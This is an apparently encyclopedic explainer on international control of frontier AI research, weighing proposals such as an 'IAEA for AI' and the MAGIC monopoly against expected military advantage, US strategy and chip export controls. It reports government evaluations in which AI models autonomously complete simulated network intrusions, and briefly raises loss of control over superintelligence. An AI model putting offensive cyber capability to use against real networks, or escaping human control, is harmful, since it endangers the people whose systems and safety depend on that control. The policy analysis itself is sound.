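# National security and the international control of AI research

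## What does handing AI research to an international body involve?

International control of artificial intelligence (AI) would place the most advanced AI research under the inspection, management or ownership of a body that answers to many states. The phrase "international control" comes from the 1940s, when governments argued over who should own atomic energy. The first plan for such control failed in 1946. Researchers, company heads and some heads of government now propose similar arrangements for AI, ranging from a hotline between two governments to a single world laboratory with no competitors allowed. The usual explanation for governments' reluctance is national security, since states expect AI to matter in war and espionage and do not want to help a rival overtake them.

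### The basic terms

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing computer code or summarising documents. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time, together with the research that produces them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term similarly, for models at or near the state of the art. The systems that count as frontier AI change as the technology advances, which makes the term awkward to use in a treaty.

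Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers need to train and run AI. The first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI. Regulators measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He explains that regulators use this crude measure because chips can be counted before training, while developers often discover what a model can do only afterwards.

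Model weights are the numbers a system learns during training, stored as a file. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Keeping the weights private gives only partial protection, because a competitor can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that this technique, called distillation, can spread advanced capabilities from systems whose weights were never released.

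A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. A single general-purpose AI model can have both. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an intelligence service exploit them. A state therefore cannot easily hand over its civilian AI research to an international body and keep its military research.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require AGI to match the most competent humans, and note that a few writers think AI has already done so. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all domains. Rendall and his co-authors think it could follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, but concede that the pace is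 highly uncertain.

The Trump administration has given "super intelligence", or SI, a second meaning by using it for AI in general. When the United States and China announced an agreement on AI in September 2026, the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents", as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Both terms referred to ordinary present-day AI.

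### Four degrees of commitment

The proposals differ most in what a state would have to give up.

| What the state gives up | Exchange of information | Inspected limits | Pooled research | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Incident channel | "IAEA for AI" | "CERN for AI" | MAGIC |
| Secrecy | About accidents | About large data centres and test results | About the joint project's work | About all frontier work |
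| Freedom to build | Nothing | Training beyond the agreed limits | Nothing | All training above a threshold |
| Staff | Nothing | Nothing | Some researchers | Leading researchers |
| Weights | Nothing | Possibly access for testers | Those of joint models | Those of all new frontier models |
| Right to go it alone | Nothing | Keeps it, under inspection | Nothing | All of it |

Exchanging information requires the least change from governments. The US-China agreement of September 2026 provides for a channel through which each government can alert the other to serious AI incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the wider dialogue is also meant to share good practice in testing advanced models. Laboratories on both sides carry on as before. Each government gives up the option of staying silent after an accident, but this depends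 on its honesty, since it decides what to report. A truthful alert still has a drawback for the sender, because it tells the other side something about what the sender's systems can do.

Under inspected limits, a state keeps its own programme but accepts rules for it and lets outsiders check compliance. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to verify that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. Under Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency, each government would first require its companies by law to give notice of frontier training runs, protect their weights, report on the use of large data centres and submit to independent tests. The agency would then align these national regimes, monitor them and eventually try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share its benefits, much as the IAEA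 promotes civilian nuclear energy. To press states to take part, the proposal would bar those without a certified regime from importing the most advanced chips.

How much secret information this exposes depends on the method of checking. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. In principle, the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. Safety tests could require more disclosure, and Belfield allows that national evaluators may need access to the model weights.

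In pooled research, several states contribute money, computing capacity and scientists to a common institution and share what it produces. Advocates often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Member states would not have to close anything at home. A government could send its second-best people to the joint laboratory and keep the best for itself, so pooling may constrain a state less than inspection would. The four degrees are therefore not quite in order of strictness, since pooling requires a state to give up staff and knowledge, while inspection limits its freedom of action.

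Belfield also proposes a related idea, a frontier project run by the United States with its allies and their companies. He argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology firms or by single states. The project would start as a pilot, grow, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. It would therefore move from pooled research towards a monopoly held by one bloc. A government outside the bloc might see it less as international control than as a stronger competitor.

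Creating an international monopoly means closing national programmes. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one body may develop advanced AI, with training runs above a set size banned everywhere else. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which by Belfield's figures is a twentieth of the compute already used to train GPT-4 and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which several governments had only begun to ask companies questions. Members would order cloud-computing firms to refuse larger runs, verify one another's enforcement, and stop supplying chips and chip-making equipment to states that did not join or broke the rules.

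The consortium's site would be among the most secure on Earth, and its critical systems would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments, and have their private lives monitored. They could be imprisoned for disclosing secrets, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left. The site should be on neutral ground, with Singapore suggested as a possible location. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would also task the consortium with preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

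A member of MAGIC would share in the scientific and economic benefits, beginning with medical and other narrow research, but might not get access to the research itself. Hausenloy and his co-authors want the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries, and they accept that many states might join the ban while few take part in the most advanced work. A member would also give up control over the pace of research, since the consortium would stop whenever it could not show that its systems were safe. These are modest sacrifices for a state with no frontier programme, but the United States or China would give up an existing lead in exchange for a minority voice. Hausenloy and his co-authors expressly leave political feasibility aside, so they do not explain why either country would accept.

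The "CERN for AI" and MAGIC would both have a joint laboratory, so they are easily confused, but they differ in what the law allows outside it. The "CERN for AI" would pool research in an international programme that runs alongside national ones, while MAGIC would have a monopoly that replaces them. A third approach, limits checked by inspection, involves no joint laboratory.

### Why a state must first deal with companies

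Unlike atomic weapons, which came out of government projects, frontier AI comes mostly from private companies, mainly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected single training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions, and thought that by 2030 the largest might need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. No university or start-up can raise such sums. He estimated that a regulator would have to watch only five to ten companies worldwide.

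Rich governments could pay as well, but they have mostly left the work to business. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, which all had heavy state involvement. Relying on business also leaves officials poorly informed. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that policymakers know little about how companies build and safeguard their most advanced models, especially those used only internally, so a government might not know exactly what it was offering to hand over. Meanwhile, the companies discuss limits among themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards before each further step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than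 people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

A state that wants to hand frontier AI research to an international body must first gain power over that research. If the body runs a channel for reporting incidents, it may be enough to require companies to report accidents. Limits checked by inspectors require a right to enter private data centres. If the body is to have a monopoly, the state must stop some of its most valuable firms from doing the work investors fund them to do.

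Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the United States might use the Defense Production Act to concentrate frontier AI training in a single public project. The act lets the executive direct the distribution of scarce materials and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. A president could claim the compute the project needs, which would in effect end frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company. Lawyers would contest this, particularly if Congress had not approved it.

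Centralising AI research under a national government could backfire on supporters of international control, because the government would gain a strategic asset and new reasons to guard it. The best-known American call for centralisation came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach AGI first.

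### The claim to be tested

Few governments deny that the dangers of AI cross borders. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. In it, they cite serious risks to safety and security and ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared that institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

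Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. Russia did not sign either, so no permanent member of the UN Security Council had signed. The states with the most military power stayed out even though the call was not binding, but it remained open for them to join.

In November 2026, President Trump told a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he has argued that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told the same meeting a day earlier that the absence of global governance was an "enormous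 risk".

These events suggest that governments acknowledge shared dangers but tend to accept less of a proposal the more it touches military capability. This claim still needs testing, and there are at least two reasons to doubt it. One is that deeper commitments also require states to spend more money and give up more sovereignty and commercial advantage. A state that refuses a monopoly may be protecting its companies, or may dislike international bodies on principle. Trump's words fit that explanation quite well, because he rejects civilian rules along with military ones.

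The other seems to point the opposite way. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent, whose account appears in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two strongest AI powers thus accepted a military restraint. But no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, and it limits how the two armed forces use AI without reducing what either may build. It counts against the crudest form of the claim, that states will accept nothing military, but leaves open whether they will accept limits on the capability itself. Nuclear history offers better evidence, because it includes both agreements that bind states deeply on civilian research and agreements that cut directly into weapons programmes.

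## What military advantage do governments expect from advanced AI?

A state that hands over its frontier AI research also gives up any military advantage the research would have brought. Estimates of that advantage range from modest gains, like those of the first armies to use drones, to domination of every other state. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which seems to belong near the upper end, although it is vague about what the winner would gain.

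Much of the detailed public argument comes from academics and technology executives, who do not speak for any government. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that AI could overturn the balance of power. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) are more divided in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of five papers commissioned by RAND, an American policy research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks nuclear weapons would limit what even superintelligence could do for its owner.

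### Cyber attack and defence

An attacker takes over a computer network by finding a weak machine, breaking in, stealing passwords, and moving from machine to machine. Few people can do this well, and each can work on only a few targets at a time. A state with an equally skilled AI system could run as many copies as its chips could support. Its spies could then steal more secrets, and its armed forces could disable more of the systems an enemy needs to fight. Defenders also gain if they use the same skill to repair their networks before attackers get in.

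Cyber is also the use with the strongest public measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at that limit.

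Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

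AISI tracks the speed of progress with a larger set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six tasks take eight hours or more and there are few timed expert attempts at them.

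The simulations leave out much of what makes a military network hard to attack. They have no human defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it is inside, not that it could attack well-defended ones. A military attacker would also need to stay hidden, perhaps for months, and to know how the damage would affect the enemy's operations, but a simulated company network provides no evidence that a model could do either.

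Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released without a catastrophe following. The lack of a catastrophe may be reassuring about criminals, but it is weak evidence about states, because a government that found a valuable software flaw might save it for a war.

There is some direct evidence that frontier models help defenders. AISI staff spent two weeks using these models to look for errors in a test copy of their research platform. They found several, including one in the cloud set-up that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

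If rivals have similar AI, cyber weapons might discourage war. Fearon points out that commanders who suspect an enemy has penetrated their systems cannot trust a complicated operation to work. He sees danger in a one-sided advantage, where a state removes every intrusion from its own networks and disables its enemy's communications at the same time. This could greatly strengthen an ordinary military attack, at least briefly, but he does not know whether such a scenario is realistic.

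### Intelligence, weapons and command

Intelligence agencies collect more images, intercepted messages and sensor readings than their analysts can examine. AI can sort this material and combine readings from different sensors into one picture of where an enemy's forces are (sensor fusion). Much of the military value comes from targeting, which means finding something and hitting it before it moves. Fearon expects AI to improve the scale, speed and accuracy of targeting, and gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

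Better analysis would still leave much hidden. Fearon observes that a general who chooses a line of attack by a private coin toss is unpredictable until the order goes out. Forecasts of wars are also hard to check, because each war is unique and provides almost no test data. And an enemy can use AI to deceive. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate false signals about a state's intentions and forces.

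Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets with little or no human involvement. They don't need a constant radio link, which an enemy could jam, and a few operators can deploy many of them. Fearon says drones have already helped early adopters, including Azerbaijan in conquering Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine in holding off Russian advances. He guesses that once several states have AI weapons, defenders will benefit more than attackers, because attackers must cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

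AI could help military commanders respond to threats faster. Rendall and colleagues regard this speed as a danger as well as an advantage, since leaders would have less time to think in a crisis. They worry that a weaker nuclear power might let machines decide when to launch, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Adversaries can also manipulate current AI systems, which makes these systems risky to rely on in battle.

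### Research and economic growth

AI might help states invent weapons faster. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation", including new kinds of drone and electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics. Fearon accepts that AI is good at well-defined technical problems, such as predicting protein shapes. But a design for a drone swarm is of no military use until someone has built the factories and the armed forces have learned to use the product. That takes thousands of decisions by people and organisations that will disagree with each other. He suspects that the largest military benefit may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which would depend more on politics and administration than on the AI.

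Biological weapons are an exception to the usual conflict between security and cooperation. Fearon worries less about states using AI to make them than about individuals and terrorist groups doing so, because a state has to fear retaliation and infecting its own people. Rival governments could therefore share an interest in restricting this use of AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

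Economic growth from advanced AI would pay for weapons of every kind. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if AI systems can do the work of skilled employees, a state's power will depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it has and how good its models are. The growth could be very fast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But the respondents were predicting an unprecedented event, and their expertise is in AI rather than in economics or industry.

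If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, they could find better training methods, design better chips and help factories make more of them, and each improvement would help with the next. This process is often called an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of it. If it happens, a state could gain far more from frontier research than the other military uses of AI combined would suggest.

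### The argument for a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. According to Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, people who expect such an advantage have in mind attacks that nobody can defend against, protection even from a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

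The argument that AI could provide such an advantage needs three premises:

1. A lead in AI compounds, so that a state slightly ahead today will be far ahead later.
2. The lead converts into force that the state can use against its rivals.
3. The lead lasts long enough for the state to build that force and use it.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In "subnuclear dominance", one state can subdue its rivals without undermining their nuclear deterrents, perhaps with a cyber weapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. In a "strategic monopoly", nuclear weapons no longer deter the leading state, and its rivals are at its mercy. They suggest that a sole owner of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

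### Does a lead compound?

A lead can become more important even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If some measure of capability doubles every *T* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). The cyber results allow a rough calculation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If *L* is that gap and *T* is 4.7 months, the leader could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower could.

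A lead of four to seven months is useful but hardly decisive. If AI sped up its own development until capability doubled every month, the same lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 16 to 128. A decisive advantage therefore depends on an acceleration that has not yet happened on that scale, and limits on chip production or electricity might prevent it. The length of tasks a model can complete is also only a rough guide to military power, since a model that can work alone for 100 times as long does not make an army 100 times stronger.

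### Could it overcome nuclear deterrence?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could use a lead in AI to dominate the other without first overcoming nuclear deterrence. That deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities even after a surprise attack. States protect this ability by hiding some weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers.

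Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might remove that protection. Better detection might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. AI might also locate every mobile missile launcher, or make missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. They present these as possibilities and do not show in detail how any of them would work.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons made economic and military superiority less decisive. Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so having the larger economy and army mattered a great deal. Nuclear weapons let a weak state threaten those cities directly. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but American superiority in warheads, tanks and money has not made it safe to invade. Fearon compares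 older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares about the dispute as on which side is stronger.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned, in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If the attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. Backup systems could improve the odds, but the attacker could not reliably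 know by how much.

The target could also make the problem harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or hiding weapons on the seabed. It could move submarines to large inland lakes, out of reach of the ships that hunt them. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Rivals would respond similarly to an improved missile shield, for example by building missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggling small nuclear devices into the defender's country. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields, which suggests that even a watchful state can miss such an operation.

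Fearon makes a strong case that an AI lead would not automatically cancel nuclear deterrence. Its main weakness is timing, because countermeasures take time to build and he concedes that the speed of the response would matter. He also concedes that a defender could do little against an AI that could brainwash leaders or officers, though he regards this as fanciful. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits on what a superintelligence could do. They liken people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to guess how humans might defeat them. But if nobody can foresee what a superintelligence could do, that is no more evidence for a decisive advantage than against one.

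The reply also barely covers smaller advantages. A state with an AI lead might still seize disputed territory, defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or win the opening stage of a war over Taiwan. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally have more to fear from a rival's lead than the United States or China does.

### How long does a lead last?

Several organisations have estimated how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Epoch AI compares them on a capability index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with its leading American competitors on nine tests.

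| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 behind leading American models, 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models on cyber tasks, 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
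| Open-weight behind closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

These estimates show a short American lead. It may have shrunk further in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one widely followed comparison of text models. American government testers later found a clearer American lead in cyber attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts.

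The United States and China look almost level when compared by model performance. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between their best models at 2.7%. A small gap in scores can still take months to close, so this figure and the estimates in the table may both be right. The estimates in months are more useful for judging whether a state would have time to exploit its lead.

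On current evidence, the first country to build AGI would usually have too little time to turn its lead into a military advantage. Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. If a rival could build a similar system within a year, it would have its own before the leader had finished converting its forces. The rival may not have to do the research itself, because open-weight models are free to download and spies might steal the weights of closed ones. For this reason, some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect any advantage to be short-lived. Mueller thinks China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and then trying to make better practical use of it.

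There are three reasons for caution about this conclusion. The estimates mostly compare models by release date, so they could miss a large lead that a company kept inside its laboratory. They also measure model quality but not the number of chips available to run the models, and a state with equally good models but far fewer chips could do less with them. Finally, a short lead is most likely to be useful in cyber operations, where measured progress is also fastest. Cyber weapons need no new factories or lengthy troop training, so a lead of a few months might be long enough to steal secrets or damage a network.

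### Why uncertainty can be enough

A government may refuse to give up its AI research even if it thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely, because it cannot rule one out. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a rival would gain such an advantage if their own state stopped. The resulting loss could include the state's independence. The expected loss from stopping is the probability of that outcome multiplied by the size of the loss, so it can be large even when the probability is small. Because experts such as Fearon and Hendrycks disagree so widely, officials cannot easily show that the probability is zero.

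A country's AI capability is also hard for outsiders to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that it can't be counted the way aircraft and missiles can, and that tests of AI are imprecise. Two governments may look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is ahead, or each fear that it is behind. Mueller argues that in such a situation leaders' beliefs about AGI affect their decisions more than the technology's real progress does. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a government that fears one may act as though it were possible.

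In the volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how to reduce this danger. Kreps thinks that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main source of risk, and that faster and more open progress could give rivals a shared understanding of what AI can do. Brundage in effect treats speed as part of the problem, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. Faster progress would reduce uncertainty only if rivals could see its results, and states that expect a military advantage have reason to hide them.

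The same reasoning about small probabilities can support restraint. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing states could lose control of superintelligence, which would harm everyone, including the winner of the race. A government that takes a 2% chance of foreign domination seriously has no good reason to ignore an equal chance of losing control. Uncertainty therefore explains why a government might keep its research, but does not prove that keeping it is safer.

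Uncertainty about AI's military value gives a government a reason to avoid commitments it cannot undo. A state can close its national programme later if the dangers turn out to be greater than expected, but it might need years to rebuild the programme after closing it and sending its leading researchers to an international laboratory. A government can accept a channel for communicating about incidents, or even join a shared laboratory, while continuing its own programme. Joining an international monopoly would require it to give up that programme before it knew the military value of the research.

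## How do governments protect AI as a national asset, and are they racing?

The United States restricts who may buy or rent the best AI chips, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also restricted who could use two leading models. These measures are better evidence of how much a government values frontier AI than speeches about future wars, because they cost companies money and irritate allies. They also directly affect international control, because foreigners who are forbidden to use a model cannot work on it in a joint laboratory.

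### American strategy under two presidents

The Biden administration set out its policy in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The administration wanted the United States to lead the world in developing AI, use powerful AI for national security, and build international rules with allies and partners. It warned that losing the technological edge would greatly harm American security and weaken human rights and democratic norms abroad.

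Much of NSM-25 concerns how the United States can stay ahead in AI. Officials made it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners work in the country, because the American AI industry depends heavily on immigrant scientists and engineers. They also ordered faster permits for data centres and the power lines that supply them.

The defensive part shows more suspicion of foreigners. It lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods rival states have used to collect American science. Biden told the intelligence agencies to find the points where foreign states could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. He also told the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would reveal how American companies train their models.

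This complicates pooled research, since a "CERN for AI" would be a research collaboration by design. NSM-25 allows some joint work and offers public computing resources to "trusted international collaborators", but a laboratory that admitted China would be unlikely to qualify.

The Trump administration changed the tone. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Despite the plan's title, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, count only two mentions of China in it, neither about the country's political aims. Dodge and Hochberg are hawks, and they consider this a flaw. They also criticize the National Security Strategy of November 2025 for stressing the economic side of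 China's challenge, and the 2026 National Defense Strategy for calling a "decent peace" with China possible. They think the administration wants to win an economic and technological contest and has thought too little about the political one.

Trump signed his own directive on AI and security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt the best commercial and open-source systems for their missions, and make sure these systems stay controllable. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that agencies must also form closer partnerships with AI companies and guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Two experts in the Council on Foreign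 Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describe the memorandum as part of a wider agenda to speed up American AI, undo Biden's oversight requirements and keep the country's dominance over China.

Biden and Trump disagreed about safety rules and international institutions, but both wanted the United States to lead and treated private companies' research as something the state should protect. American reluctance to share frontier research therefore did not begin with Trump and may well outlast him. Even Biden planned to develop international rules with allies and partners, which is very different from giving research to a body that includes rivals.

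Neither directive goes as far as the Manhattan Project for AGI that the congressional commission proposed in 2024. The commission can only make recommendations, so its proposal reflects what some people in Washington wanted rather than a government decision.

### China and the states that want their own AI

In 2017, China's State Council published its main long-term AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also applies military-civil fusion to AI, a policy under which civilian companies and universities share technology with the armed forces and vice versa. A foreign government that knows of the policy will find it hard to believe that any Chinese laboratory is purely civilian. Chinese officials could say much the same about American laboratories, since NSPM-11 directs the military to adapt commercial AI and work more closely with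 the companies that make it.

More recent Chinese plans put a lot of weight on using AI widely. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council aimed for new AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss the proposal as a way for Beijing to set the rules while appearing cooperative. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article that covers it, and that they edited the result.)

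Some middle powers want "sovereign" AI, which usually means models they can build, or at least run, without another government's permission. In 2025 India chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build a national language model, and South Korea selected five teams to compete for a similar task. Both countries aim mainly to protect themselves against losing access to foreign models, a worry that became more realistic in June 2026. Neither is likely to overtake the United States or China this way.

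### Controls on chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control, because a few companies make the most advanced ones and each chip is a physical object that someone has to ship. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for export licences. Its October 2022 controls limited China's ability to buy advanced computing chips or to make chips that BIS calls "critical for military advantage". The rules have since changed several times.

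| Date | American measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on China's access to advanced chips and chip-making | In force, with revisions |
| October 2023 | Reinforces the 2022 limits | In force, with revisions |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: sorts countries into tiers and controls some model weights | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| June 2026 | Licence for any foreigner's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted after 18 days |
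| November 2026 | Licence for chips that give Chinese companies remote computing power | In force |

The 2022 controls left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one abroad and use it over the internet. Data centres in South-east Asia built a business on these rentals. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

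The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' maximum speed. TechCrunch calculates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

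Suppose a Japanese firm wants to import 1,000 H200 chips and rent all of them to a Chinese developer. The chips total about 16 million units, so the exporter needs a licence. It would still need one if the firm split the chips between two linked data centres or rented them out through a middleman. If the firm was already renting out the chips when the rule came out, it would have 90 days to obtain a licence. If it first rented them to a Japanese customer, it would need permission to switch to the Chinese one.

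The limit is far below what a frontier developer needs, so the rule also covers a lot of ordinary commercial computing. BIS excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. For everything else, exporters must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and a company that sets up enough shell firms may still evade the limit.

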